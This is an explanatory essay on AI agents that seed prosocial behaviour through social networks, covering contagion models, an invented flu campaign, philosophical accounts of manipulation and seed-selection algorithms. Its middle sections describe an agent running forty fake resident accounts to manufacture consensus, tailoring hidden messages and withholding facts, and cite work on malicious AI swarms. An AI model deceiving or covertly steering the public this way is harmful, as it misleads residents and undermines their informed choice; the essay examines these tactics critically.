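# When an AI agent that spreads prosocial behavior through a social network becomes manipulative

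## What network seeding is and what an AI agent adds

Network seeding is a way to change a population's behavior by reaching a few people first, often chosen for whom they know, and counting on the change to spread from them to the rest. Public health agencies and development programs use it mainly because they cannot reach everyone. Researchers have used AI to choose those first people since at least 2018. By late 2026, an AI agent (software built around a language model that pursues a goal over many steps and can act on its own) can also write to them, talk with them, book their appointments and track what happens next. A campaign could use the same abilities to steer people without their knowledge.

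A social network is a set of people and the relationships between them, online or face to face. Researchers call the people nodes and the relationships ties. What counts as a tie depends on what researchers ask. In *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments*, Airoldi and Christakis (2024) mapped the ties among 24,702 people in 176 isolated villages in Honduras. They asked people whom they spent free time with, whom they talked to about private matters and who their close friends were, and drew a tie if either person named the other. Households had 7.7 close connections on average. Asking who lends money to whom would have produced a different network in the same villages.

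A seed is a person who receives an intervention first, in the hope that others will follow. In Honduras the seeds were whole households, and the intervention was 22 months of home counseling on the health of mothers and small children. Spillover is the effect of an intervention on people who did not receive it. *Methods for Assessing Spillover in Network-Based Studies of HIV/AIDS Prevention* notes that epidemiologists also call it interference or dissemination. Airoldi and Christakis illustrate it with a village of 58 people. Two of them are seeds and take up a new practice, and the spillover is the four other villagers who have taken it up from them by the follow-up. The researchers surveyed everyone in the real villages, counseled or not, because surveying only the seeds would have missed the spillover.

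*Promotion of behavioural change for health in a heterogeneous population* (Schimmelpfennig, Vogt and colleagues, 2021) splits the total effect of an antismoking campaign into a direct effect, from smokers who quit because they saw the campaign, and an indirect effect, or spillover, from smokers who quit because they saw people around them quitting. Under some conditions, the spillover is larger than the direct effect.

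### Simple and complex contagion

How far a behavior spreads depends on how many people it takes to persuade the next person. *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) distinguishes simple contagions from complex ones, and most later work uses this distinction. In a simple contagion, one contact can be enough. Someone who hears a soccer score from a friend can repeat it and learns nothing from hearing it again. In a complex contagion, people usually need to see several others adopt a behavior before they do.

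*Complex contagions* (Centola, 2022) gives an everyday example of complex contagion. In March 2013, nearly three million Facebook users changed their profile picture within a week to a red and pink equals sign, in support of same-sex marriage. Two Facebook researchers, Bogdan State and Lada Adamic, compared this with the spread of popular photos on the site. The photos passed from person to person after a single contact on average, while most people changed their profile picture only after several friends had done so. Both acts were easy, but changing the picture could start a quarrel with friends who held the opposite view, so people waited until others had changed theirs.

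A person's threshold is the number or share of their contacts who must adopt a behavior before they do. Repeated exposure to the same contact counts only once toward the threshold. In a simple contagion, each exposure has a probability P of passing the behavior on, so the chance of adopting it after E exposures is 1 − (1 − P)^E. If P is 10%, a colleague who has adopted the behavior and brings it up ten times has about a 65% chance of passing it on. If the listener has a threshold of two people, that colleague alone can't persuade them, even by bringing it up a hundred times.

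That strict version rarely fits real people, because some will act on a single friend's example. *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off* (2024) uses a looser definition with two probabilities. A person adopts with probability p₁ when fewer contacts than the threshold have adopted, and with probability p₂ once the threshold is reached. The contagion is simple if p₁ and p₂ are equal and complex if p₂ is higher, though even in a complex contagion one contact may sometimes be enough. For instance, someone might have a 2% chance of getting a flu shot after one friend does and a 10% chance after three.

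Centola and Macy give four reasons why people wait for more than one source before adopting something. Some things, like fax machines, are more useful when others have them too. Some are hard to believe in until several people vouch for them, and some look odd or improper until enough people do them. Others, like joining a protest, depend on people stirring up each other's emotions. In *Complex Contagions*, Guilbeault, Becker and Centola (2017) add a rule of thumb that whatever is costly, difficult or unfamiliar probably spreads as a complex contagion. They point out that diseases are typically simple contagions while the measures that prevent them are typically complex ones, so a network that spreads a virus quickly may spread the precautions poorly.

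The same contagion can be simple in some cases and complex in others, though. *Social Norm Diffusion in Societies* (2026) lists gossip among the simple contagions, but Centola and Macy allow that gossip can be complex when nobody believes it without independent confirmation. Getting a flu shot is probably also mixed. It is familiar and quick, so some people need only a reminder, while others distrust it and wait to see what their friends do.

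### An invented campaign

In a hypothetical town of 10,000 adults, 40% get a flu shot. The health department asks an AI agent to raise the figure to 55% and gives it a budget for 200 first contacts. Reaching the target would take 1,500 more vaccinated adults, at least 1,300 of them from outside that first group, so the campaign would depend mostly on influence spreading from person to person.

Raising vaccination from 40% to 55% means vaccinating 1,500 more people. If all 200 seeds were people who would otherwise have skipped the shot, and every one of them agreed, the department would still need 1,300 more, or 6.5 for each seed. If it picked the seeds at random, about 80 of them would have had the shot anyway, and the gap would grow to at least 1,380. The seeds also make up only 2% of the adults, while the smallest share that Airoldi and Christakis tried in the villages that received any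 counseling was 5%. To reach 55%, the plan needs a great deal of spillover or some other way of reaching people.

Vaccination is not an easy case for spillover either. In a complex contagion, people who have not adopted the behavior also influence others, because, as Centola points out, those around them take their abstaining as a sign that the behavior is not widely accepted. If the vaccinated are spread evenly through the town, a resident with ten contacts knows six who skip the shot. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also point out that the risk to an unvaccinated person falls as more people get vaccinated. Unlike a campaign to quit smoking, a successful vaccination campaign therefore gives people who are still unvaccinated a reason to skip the shot.

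The department has six things to settle before the agent sends its first message.

1. Whom to seed. The 200 could be the best-connected people in town, a random draw, or clusters of people who know each other.
2. How much reinforcement to arrange, that is, whether to leave it to chance that a hesitant resident sees one vaccinated friend or to make sure that the resident sees four.
3. Whether automated accounts take part in the town's online groups, and under what names.
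4. What the messages say, and whether everyone gets the same ones.
5. What to reward the system for. Bookings are easy to count and are not vaccinations. Health Data Management's *Sierra says an AI agent doubled mammogram bookings* (2026) reports a vendor's success of just this kind, with completed screenings as the next thing to measure.
6. Who gives permission, and what a resident who objects can do about it.

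### What an AI agent changes

A human team would have to take the same steps. Two nurses and a volunteer, for example, would ask around for people everyone knows, print a leaflet, phone as many residents as they could and check the totals in spring. An AI agent changes what is practical at nearly every step, starting with mapping the network.

Most methods for choosing seeds require knowledge of the whole network, and Airoldi and Christakis call mapping one face to face "costly, time-consuming, and often infeasible." An agent with access to the right data can instead infer ties from who replies to whom online or who shares an address or an employer. These inferences will sometimes be wrong, since people who share an employer may never speak. The agent also doesn't need anyone's cooperation. The villagers in Honduras agreed to take part and named their friends themselves, but residents whose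 ties an agent infers may never learn that it has mapped them.

Researchers used software to choose seeds before today's chatbots existed. *Bridging the Gap Between Theory and Practice in Influence Maximization* (Yadav, Wilder and colleagues, 2018) describes two programs, HEALER and DOSIM, that recommended seeds in the social networks of homeless young people to spread awareness of HIV. The closest real forerunner of the invented campaign is a later trial, reported in *Clinical trial of an AI-augmented intervention for HIV prevention* (Wilder, Onasch-Vera and colleagues, 2020). In that trial, AI chose peer leaders among homeless youth, who then encouraged their contacts to protect themselves. Wilder and colleagues found that key risk behaviors fell significantly in the AI group, but not in a group that used a standard public health method or in one that the researchers only observed. Both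 research teams called their software AI, and HEALER and DOSIM were also called agents, but the software only chose the people who would talk to their contacts.

An agent can now also talk with thousands of people at once, each in a separate conversation. According to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), one research project on political persuasion ran 91,000 AI dialogues with nearly 77,000 people in the UK. Kayser (2026), in *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do*, reports that Amazon's system now handles routine patient calls on its own, including outside office hours. An agent could therefore persuade a resident at eleven at night and book the appointment in the same conversation.

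Private conversations with the agent might not be enough. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* describes a randomized trial in China with 2,671 parents of girls aged 12 to 15. After two weeks, 7.1% of parents in classes with access to a chatbot had got their daughters vaccinated against HPV or made an appointment, compared with 1.8% in classes without it. If the agent talked with all 6,000 unvaccinated adults in the invented town and achieved the same 5.3-point increase, it would gain about 320 people, roughly a fifth of what the department wants. The comparison is rough, because most of those parents had to pay for the vaccine and were deciding for a child, and a flu campaign would run longer than two weeks. Still, the department could easily fall short this way, and would then have a strong reason to look for ways to make residents influence each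 other.

Because the agent talks to each resident separately, only that resident sees what it said, and two neighbors may hear quite different reasons for getting the same shot. With a leaflet, everyone in town can read the same text, including the local doctor, who might spot a mistake in it.

The agent can also adjust its approach based on results. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes a trial of therapy for chronic pain in which an AI system used patients' repeated feedback to choose the intensity and form of the next contact. The results were no worse than those of standard therapy by telephone, and therapists spent much less time on it. In the town, the agent could drop a message that fails on Monday and send a better one on Tuesday, whereas the nurses would have reprinted their leaflet the next year. The agent would keep using whatever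 messages work, even if nobody had decided beforehand that they were acceptable.

An agent might also fail to argue for the goal it is given. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026) found that, in simulated populations, campaign agents built on language models did not always promote the side they were assigned. A health department would have to read a sample of the conversations to be sure its agent was recommending the vaccine.

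Finally, one agent can run many accounts. A language model can create forty personas with different ages, tempers and spelling habits with little more work than creating one, while a nurse posing as forty residents would need forty writing styles and a lot of time.

### Two papers from early 2026

Two papers co-written by the Yale sociologist Nicholas Christakis portray such agents very differently. *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, 2026) models bots scattered through a social network to find how many best steer it toward cooperation, "for the greater good." It cites as a precedent a 2017 experiment in which Hirokazu Shirado and Christakis improved coordination in human groups by adding bots that behaved a little erratically.

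Two months earlier, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) had warned of coordinated AI agents that produce synthetic consensus, the false appearance that many independent people agree. The paper, which has 22 authors including Christakis, cites the same 2017 experiment, this time as a sign that agents without central direction can affect a whole network.

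The invented town helps show what, apart from the goal, separates the bots in one paper from the swarm in the other, because the goal there stays fixed. Suppose forty automated accounts join the town's online groups and each mentions having had the flu shot on Tuesday. Forty residents posting the same words would serve the same goal, but they would actually have had the shot, and each would be a separate source. The accounts are all one source, and they could carry a hesitant reader past a threshold only because the reader mistakes them for forty people. If the department labeled every account as its own, it would still be seeking the same 1,500 vaccinations, but the posts would probably persuade fewer people.

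## How to tell manipulation from persuasion in a population

Most people would call it manipulative to invent forty neighbors. Explaining why is harder, but a health department needs an explanation to tell which of its other tactics have the same fault. For example, it might want to ask a popular hairdresser to talk about her flu shot, or tell residents how many people on their street have had one.

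Philosophers usually start by distinguishing manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives people reasons and leaves the choice to them, and from coercion, which leaves them no reasonable choice. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, last revised March 2026), begins with Irving, who has failed to convince Tonya by argument. He has ten other tactics left, such as exaggerating, nagging, sulking, making her feel guilty, warning her that her friends will reject her, or making her doubt her own judgment. People might reasonably call any of these manipulation, but it isn't obvious what they have in common.

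### What makes an influence manipulative

Concealment is the obvious candidate for what separates manipulation from persuasion. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The forty accounts fit this definition well, since readers of the town's online groups can't easily discover that one agent writes for all of the accounts. Many uses of framing fit it too. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when told that 90% of patients survive it than when told that 10% die, and few would notice that the wording had affected their decision.

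Peer pressure is the standard counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden. Suppose a warehouse crew tells a workmate every morning that he is letting them down by skipping the flu shot, and refuses to eat lunch with him until he gets it. He can see what they are doing and what they want, but many people would still say they manipulated him. Radim Belohrad (2019) holds that manipulators always hide their motives by projecting intentions other than their real ones, as Iago does when he poses as Othello's friend in order to destroy him. But the crew doesn't hide its intentions either, so the example also counts against Belohrad's view.

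Another idea is that manipulation is a kind of trick. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) defines it as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. A belief falls short if it is false, and guilt falls short if the person did nothing to deserve it. Attention falls short if it is focused on something that hardly matters to the choice. The ideals are the influencer's own, so someone who spreads a false rumor in good faith isn't manipulating anyone. A department that knowingly inflated the number of vaccinated residents would be manipulating people by this definition.

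The crew would not, because they have told their workmate nothing false. He really will eat alone. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, raises the same difficulty about social proof, the use of others' behavior as a guide to one's own. He thinks Jim Jones's People's Temple clearly used it to manipulate its members, although exploiting people's tendency to follow a crowd does not seem deceptive.

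Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King (1986), writing about consent in medicine, describe a patient who takes a drug because his doctor will be upset if he doesn't. The doctor has not convinced him, and he could refuse, though it would be awkward. They classify such cases, which lie between persuasion and coercion, as manipulation. The warehouse crew is a good example, but the inflated count is not, because it misleads residents without pressing them to do anything. Most writers who stress pressure accept this and claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation. They could then define manipulation as "trickery or pressure," but that would not explain why one word covers both.

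Noggle has since offered an explanation, the Mistake Account, which he defends in a 2025 book. He argues that manipulators get people to make mistakes. Tricks produce faulty beliefs or feelings, and pressure produces akratic choices, which people make against their own better judgment. A parent who buys ice cream before dinner to stop a child's nagging, despite thinking it a bad idea, has made this second kind of mistake. It is less clear that the man in the warehouse has. He may judge, correctly, that a ten-minute appointment is better than a winter of lonely lunches. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes a similar case, in which Taylor hates drinking but joins in to keep a cheap room in a fraternity house.

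Other philosophers look at what happens to a person's reasons. Renzo (2021), in *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm*, holds that manipulators interfere with people's capacity to respond to reasons. They may lead someone to miss what he has reason to do, or to do it for the wrong reason. A health campaign could easily do the latter. If an agent persuaded a lonely resident that a woman he admires online prefers vaccinated men, he might sensibly get a flu vaccine, but for a reason unrelated to flu. Peer pressure is harder to classify, because Renzo sets aside cases in which someone gives another person new reasons by changing their circumstances, and a crew that really will shun its workmate has done that.

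Gorin (2014) argues in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* that people can manipulate others using only good reasons. In one of his cases, a man plans to tell a friend an outrageous lie in two months. He wins the friend's trust by giving him only sensible advice and sound arguments, but then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. If the friend later read the man's journal, he could reasonably conclude that the man had been manipulating him for two months.

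Gorin later described manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons." The schemer offers good reasons because they work, and would offer bad ones if those worked better. This description also fits the crew, who would use whatever got their workmate to the clinic. It fits less well when people manipulate without a plan, like a husband who sulks until he gets his way and has never asked himself why.

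Klenk's definition of manipulation covers the sulking husband. He defines it as negligent influence, in which the influencer does not choose a method for its ability to reveal reasons to the other person. One test is whether the influencer would have switched methods if this one had revealed no reasons. The husband would not have, and neither would the crew. Klenk also counts a cafeteria manager who places healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it, but not a marketer who puts up a poster about the real benefits of a new medicine, even if the marketer cares nothing for the people who read it. Pictures and displays of emotion can reveal reasons too, so a campaign could meet Klenk's standard without lecturing people.

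The drawback of this definition is its breadth. Klenk accepts that lovers and the parents of young children often manipulate, sometimes quite innocently. Presumably the definition also covers anyone who dresses up for a job interview, and it is odd to call that manipulation.

Perhaps no definition of manipulation fits every case. Felicia Ackerman (1995) lists features that often go with it, including deceptiveness, pressure and playing on nonrational impulses, and argues that none of them is necessary or sufficient. *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation* (Cohen 2025) develops this view at book length. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, people see an influence as manipulation when it resembles operating a person like a machine, and the resemblance comes in degrees. The resemblance is stronger if the influencer exploits a psychological weakness, hides what is going on,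 causes effects the person does not want or departs from what people expect in the situation. The crew exploits a man's need for company but hides nothing, so its conduct falls somewhere in the middle. This is probably the most accurate description of how people use the word, but it gives little help to an official who must approve or reject a message.

### Why a good outcome does not settle the matter

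Few philosophers think it is enough to defend a flu campaign by saying that most of the people it steers will be better off. A nudge is a small change in how officials present a choice, meant to help people choose better. People who object to a nudge seldom drop the objection when they learn that it helped.

One common view is that manipulation is pro tanto wrong, meaning that it always counts against an act, though other considerations can outweigh it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an FBI interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. He seems justified, but it would have been better to get the location honestly if he could. In a gentler example, Tonya has left an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision. He has helped her do what she freely chose, but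 it would still have been better to help her without manipulation.

If this view is right, a department that can reach its target with honest messages has no excuse for dishonest ones. If honest messages fall short, the department would have to show that the extra vaccinations justify the dishonesty. Raising a campaign's reach from 50% to 55% is a much weaker justification than finding a hidden bomb.

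Sunstein (2025), in *Evaluating Manipulation*, gives two reasons why manipulation is wrong, one of which is the Kantian objection that manipulators deprive people of agency and insult their dignity. Renzo argues in a later paper that this objection holds even when the manipulator and the target share a goal, because the manipulator does not leave the target free to choose whether and how to pursue it.

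The other reason concerns welfare. A manipulator replaces a person's choice about their own life with that of an outsider, who is likely to know less about it. An agent that works from averages may not know that one resident had a severe reaction to an earlier shot, or that another got vaccinated at work last week. If the agent states its reasons, both residents can see that the reasons don't apply to them, whereas a trick would work on them as well as on anyone else.

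In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen rejects the view that manipulation is always wrong to some degree. He argues that deception, exploitation and disrespect for autonomy are each absent from some cases, so none of them can make all manipulation wrong. He also denies that manipulation is bad in itself, calling it a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate and understand each other where arguments would fail or backfire. For example, a host who calms a nervous guest with a little flattery does some good and probably no harm.

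Gorin also thinks some manipulation is not wrong at all. He describes a doctor who frames the options so that a severely depressed patient makes the decision that matches her own considered judgment. In his view, this is not wrong because the patient cannot respond well enough to reasons at the time and, from her own point of view, has good reasons for the choice.

Cohen is probably right that some manipulation is harmless, but this does little to justify manipulation by the department. Patricia Greenspan (2003) suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship, and residents do not have the same understanding with a public office as a guest has with a host. Gorin's conditions do not hold for most of the town's 6,000 unvaccinated adults either. They can weigh reasons, and some have done so and declined the shot. A flu shot also protects people whom the vaccinated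 person might otherwise have infected, so the department cannot always say that it is steering residents for their own good.

### The argument that some influence is unavoidable

Some defenders of nudges reply that people cannot escape influence. A doctor explaining the risk of an operation has to give either the survival rate or the death rate first, and a cafeteria has to put something at eye level. They argue that if every option pushes people in some direction, it cannot be manipulative to pick the direction that helps. The health department could likewise argue that it has to write to somebody first and that every message has some framing.

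The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with an example set in a crowded subway car. Jones is on his way to a job interview and cannot avoid bumping into other passengers, but he deliberately bumps a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes. The rival was bound to get bumped by someone, but that does not excuse what Jones did. Similarly, the fact that people meet unplanned nonrational influences all day does not by itself entitle anyone to deliberately influence them this way.

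The comparison is a little unfair, since Jones harms his rival for his own gain and the cafeteria manager is trying to help, but it still shows that inevitability is not a justification on its own. Noggle makes a similar point against the political scientist William Riker, who defended a club chairman for arranging a series of votes in his own favor, on the grounds that no order of voting would have been neutral. Noggle replies that there may be no uniquely correct way to draw electoral districts, but that doesn't make every way equally legitimate. Similarly, the department has to write to someone first, but it still needs a good reason for choosing the people it does.

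The argument also applies only to choices that somebody has to make, such as what order the department puts its facts in. It doesn't cover running forty fake accounts, because the department doesn't have to do that.

### When influence passes through other people

Most philosophical examples involve one person influencing another directly, but most of the people a network campaign affects have no direct contact with it.

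Joel Rudinow (1978) describes a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric clinic but does not qualify for one. He climbs a water tower and pretends he will jump. The police talk him down and ask the clinic to admit him because they believe he is suicidal. The clinic's officer is not fooled but has to let him in. The police are honest, but the man has used them to get his way with the clinic. He deceives them, however, and a health campaign may not need to deceive the people who spread its message.

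Suppose the agent notices that Ruth, a hairdresser, knows many people in town. It sends her an accurate message about flu, signed by the health department, and invites her to get the shot and tell her friends about it. It does not mention why it picked her. Ruth finds the message convincing and gets the shot. She tells her friend Colin why, because she thinks he should get one too, and he books an appointment.

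Ruth has not manipulated Colin. She means what she says, she gives him reasons, and he knows that she is trying to persuade him. It is harder to say whether the department has manipulated him. It has influenced him in a way that he does not know about and could not easily discover, since even Ruth could not tell him. Taken literally, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition would make the department a manipulator, but it would also count a great deal of ordinary spillover as manipulation. A man who quits smoking because his sister quit may not know that an advertisement prompted her, and it would be strange to say that the advertiser manipulated him.

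Alan Strudler (2005) suggests a narrower test, under which changing someone's behavior through a chain of events is manipulation if the chain works only because the person is unaware of it. Colin would probably have listened to Ruth just as closely if he had known how the department chose her, because she was giving her own opinion. If the department had paid her or written her lines, knowing that might have made him listen less closely.

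On Noggle's trickery account, nobody has done anything wrong unless the department knowingly gave Ruth a false figure. If it did, Ruth would repeat the figure in good faith, and the department would have tricked Colin through an honest friend. Renzo describes two cases in which Al convinces Bianca that Clint is about to set off a bomb when he is not. In one, Al knows the claim is false, and in the other he sincerely believes it on good grounds. Bianca cannot tell the cases apart, but Al manipulates her only when he is lying.

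Colin is in much the same position as Bianca. Ruth's words and manner would not reveal whether the department had lied to her, so a reviewer would have to look at what the department told her and what it knew. This can be difficult in a large organization. Noggle points out that dozens of people may work on one political advertisement, and it is unclear whose opinion counts if only some of them think its reasons are bad. The question is harder still for an AI agent, which may not have intentions in the ordinary sense.

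Pressure can build up even if everyone is sincere and polite. One conversation with Ruth puts very little pressure on Colin. But suppose the agent also recruits his brother, his boss and two of his teammates, and all five bring up the flu shot in the same week. None of them does more than a friend might, but Colin now has five people to refuse, and the department arranged it. Faden, Beauchamp and King's account can cover this case, because all the pressure falls on one person and it makes sense to add it up.

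When tiny effects are spread across many different people, their total doesn't determine whether anyone was manipulated, because on all of the accounts that depends on how someone influenced a particular person. Suppose that a misleading sentence raises each unvaccinated resident's chance of getting the shot by two percentage points. If all 6,000 read it, about 120 more would get vaccinated, and nobody could say which 120. On Noggle's definition, manipulation is an attempt, so the department would have manipulated all 6,000 readers, including those who ignored the sentence. The total does affect how serious the wrong is. It also makes it more important that someone entitled to decide for the town approved the campaign, though that is a question of authority, not manipulation.

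On the accounts based on reasons, whether the agent manipulated Colin depends on why it used Ruth. If it picked her because people tend to copy her, and would have counted it as just as much of a success if Colin had copied her without thinking, then it was negligent in Klenk's sense, even though Ruth was not. The department could avoid this by first ruling out any method that gives residents no reasons, then choosing the people who would reach the most residents. It would then be much like the marketer with the honest poster, who presumably also wants a wall that many people walk past. So on Klenk's account, choosing well-connected people is not manipulative in itself. Cohen treats manipulation as a matter of degree and would probably consider this a mild case, with some concealment and a small departure from what Colin expects of coffee with a friend.

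Ruth may have a stronger complaint than Colin. She could easily assume that the department wrote to her about her own health, when it wrote because of the people she knows. By Belohrad's standard, a department that encouraged this assumption would be manipulating her. It could correct this by adding a sentence such as "We are writing to you first because you know a lot of people." If Ruth would have refused after reading that, the plan depended on her ignorance and would fail Strudler's test as well.

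### Four questions to ask about a campaign

A health department cannot wait for philosophers to agree on a definition of manipulation, and it may not need one. Anne Barnhill (2022) suggests that for many practical purposes it is more useful to find the feature that prompted the charge of manipulation and ask whether that kind of influence is a problem. Jongepier and Klenk (2022) argue in *Online manipulation* that if manipulative acts share no element, no single moral reason can count against all of them, so it makes sense to judge the elements separately. The accounts of manipulation contain four such elements, and each can become a question about a campaign.

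| Question | Account behind it | A tactic that fails mainly on this question |
|---|---|---|
| Is the influence open? | Hidden influence (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | Secretly paying Ruth to tell Colin what she already believes |
| Are its claims and social signals true? | Trickery (Noggle) | A signed letter that gives good reasons but inflates the number of vaccinated neighbors |
| Does it offer relevant reasons? | Responding to reasons (Gorin, Renzo) and negligence (Klenk) | A signed poster of the local goalkeeper with a bandage on her arm and not a word about flu |
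| Can people decline without a cost the campaign created? | Pressure (Faden, Beauchamp and King) | An honest letter warning that the department will publish the names of people who decline |

Social signals are anything that residents might take as evidence of what other people do or approve of, such as forty posts under forty different names. The Mistake Account supports the questions about truth and declining, since it treats both false beliefs and giving in to pressure as mistakes. Ackerman and Cohen's view is a reason to ask several questions instead of one, and to expect some answers to be matters of degree.

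The question about declining covers only negative consequences that the campaign created. People who skip the shot are more likely to catch flu, and telling them so informs them. Colin might also disappoint Ruth by saying no, but that can happen between friends without a health department's involvement. Arranging for five people to ask him in one week does count, because he would not have faced that pressure otherwise.

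The four questions can have different answers for the same tactic, and some "no" answers matter more than others. The goalkeeper poster gives no reasons, but it deceives nobody and puts little pressure on anyone, so most people would probably find it harmless. The inflated count is much worse, even in a letter that is otherwise open and well argued, because residents cannot allow for a falsehood they do not know about. The warehouse crew would do well on openness and truth but badly on how easily people can decline. Whether the crew's behavior counts as manipulation may depend on whether manipulation is defined as hidden influence or as pressure.

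A message can also be manipulative even if every statement in it is true and relevant. Breakey (2023) describes a discussion in which Anna gives Bob accurate reasons for a conclusion she believes, but deliberately withholds some facts because she thinks they would mislead him. Breakey argues that this is a form of rational manipulation. The town's agent might do the same if it predicts that residents would make too much of the fact that flu shots work better in some years than in others, and so leaves it out. Every short message leaves something out, usually for lack of space, but the agent would be leaving this out because it might change people's minds. Residents who later heard it from their doctor could fairly complain that the department had not trusted them with it.

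## Choosing whom to reach first

The department could make its 200 first contacts with the best-connected people in town, people chosen at random, or friends whom residents suggest. Researchers have tried all three methods in the field. The choice seems to affect how many people adopt a behavior less than one might expect, but it matters a good deal for the people a campaign picks and those it passes over.

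### How a computer chooses seeds

Influence maximization is the computing problem of choosing a fixed number of seeds to maximize expected adoption. Domingos and Richardson posed it for marketing, where a company might give free samples to a few people and hope they recommend the product. Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos published the first efficient method with a proven guarantee in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (2003). They used two models of how a behavior spreads.

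In the independent cascade model, each person who adopts a behavior gets one chance to persuade each contact who hasn't adopted it. If Ruth the hairdresser gets a flu shot, she tries once to persuade her friend Colin, with, say, a 10% chance of success. If Colin gets the shot, he has one chance with each of his own contacts, and the process continues until nobody new adopts. A single contact can be enough to persuade someone, so this is a model of simple contagion.

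In the linear threshold model, a person gives each contact a weight, and the weights add up to at most 1. Colin might give Ruth 0.4, his brother 0.3 and his boss 0.2. He adopts the behavior once the weights of the contacts who have adopted it add up to at least his threshold, a number between 0 and 1. If his threshold is 0.5, Ruth alone would not be enough, but Ruth and his brother together would be. Since nobody knows people's real thresholds, the model draws each one at random, with every value equally likely.

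Those random thresholds make the model less like complex contagion than it appears. Kempe and colleagues prove that it produces the same results as a model in which each person picks at most one contact at random, favoring those with more weight, and copies that contact, so nobody needs to hear from two people.

Checking every possible group of seeds is infeasible, because the number of ways to choose 200 people from 10,000 has more than 400 digits. The problem is also NP-hard in both models, so nobody knows a fast method that always finds the best group. Kempe and colleagues use a greedy algorithm. It starts with no seeds, estimates by simulation how many adopters each candidate would add, keeps the best candidate, and repeats until it has the allowed number of seeds.

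Suppose person A would reach 10 people. B would reach 9, but 7 of them are among A's 10. C would reach only 5, none of whom A or B reaches. With two seeds to choose, the greedy algorithm picks A first. B would now add 2 people and C would add 5, so it picks C, and the pair reaches 15. A and B, the two who reach the most people individually, would have reached 12 together.

The method depends on diminishing returns, meaning that a new seed never adds more to a large group of seeds than it would have added to a smaller group within it. If σ(S) is the expected number of adopters from a set of seeds S, and T contains everyone in S and possibly others, then for any further person v

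σ(S ∪ {v}) − σ(S) ≥ σ(T ∪ {v}) − σ(T).

To prove this for the independent cascade model, Kempe and colleagues imagine flipping the coin for every tie before the campaign starts. The ties whose flips succeed form a fixed map, and a person adopts exactly when a path on that map connects them to a seed. A new seed adds only the people it reaches that earlier seeds don't, and the more earlier seeds there are, the fewer people that is. The inequality holds for every set of coin flips, so it also holds for the average.

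The guarantee follows from diminishing returns. Suppose the best 200 seeds would produce 1,000 adopters. At any stage, adding all 200 to the seeds already chosen would close the remaining gap to 1,000, so at least one of them alone would close at least 1/200 of it. The greedy algorithm picks the candidate that adds the most, so it closes at least that much of the gap each round. After 200 rounds, at most (1 − 1/200)^200, or about 37%, of the original gap remains, and the algorithm has reached at least 630 people. For any number of seeds, it achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible spread, less a small allowance for errors in the simulations.

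The algorithm sometimes misses the best choice. Suppose A reaches ten people, D reaches five of those and four others, and E reaches A's other five and four more. The algorithm takes A first and then D or E, reaching 14 people. D and E together would have reached 18.

The guarantee is only a share of the best result possible in the model, and that result can itself be small. If residents seldom persuade each other about flu shots, even the ideal 200 seeds will not achieve much. The guarantee also fails if thresholds are fixed. If everyone in town needed exactly two vaccinated friends to be persuaded, Colin's first would add nothing and his second would persuade him, so returns could increase instead of diminishing. Kempe and colleagues report that if everyone has a fixed threshold, such as half of their contacts, no fast algorithm can guarantee any meaningful share of the best result, on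 the standard assumption that P and NP differ. A town full of hesitant people may be closer to the fixed-threshold case than to the two models.

The researchers simulated their algorithm on a network of 10,748 physicists linked by joint papers, about the size of the invented town. In the linear threshold model, it reached about 18% more people than seeding those with the most ties. But in the independent cascade model, with a 10% chance of success per joint paper, random seeds reached more people than the best-connected ones once there were more than 12 seeds. The first well-chosen seed set off a cascade through almost a quarter of the network, which included most of the other well-connected physicists.

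### Asking people to name a friend

Unlike the methods above, friendship-nomination targeting doesn't require a map of the network. The campaign picks people at random, asks them who their friends are, and seeds one randomly chosen friend of each. This relies on the friendship paradox: on average, people's friends have more friends than they do. Suppose Ruth has four friends, and each of them knows only her. The five of them have an average of 1.6 friends. Four of them would name Ruth and Ruth would name one of the others, so the friends they name have an average of 3.4 friends. Popular people are more likely to be chosen as seeds because they are on more people's lists.

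Kim, Hwong and colleagues (2015), in *Social network targeting to maximise population behaviour change*, tested the idea in 32 villages in Honduras with 5,773 participants. They introduced multivitamins and chlorine for purifying water through "seeds", who made up 5% of each village. For each product, the seeds were randomly chosen villagers in nine villages, friends of randomly chosen villagers in another nine, and the people others named most often (often called hubs) in a further nine. Every seed received the product, instructions and four tickets to give to people outside the household. Those people could exchange a ticket at a local shop for the same product and four more tickets.

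| How the researchers chose seeds | Ties, compared with random seeds | Vitamin tickets redeemed | Chlorine tickets redeemed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1 | 66.2% | 55.6% |
| Nominated friends | 1.4 times as many | 74.3% | 54.5% |
| Most often named | 2.2 times as many | 61.0% | 55.9% |

For vitamins, nominated friends did best and the hubs did worst, although the hubs had the most ties. For chlorine, the method made no detectable difference. Kim and colleagues suggest the results differed because vitamins were easy to use and already had a good reputation, while villagers knew chlorine mainly for washing clothes and had to learn several steps to use it.

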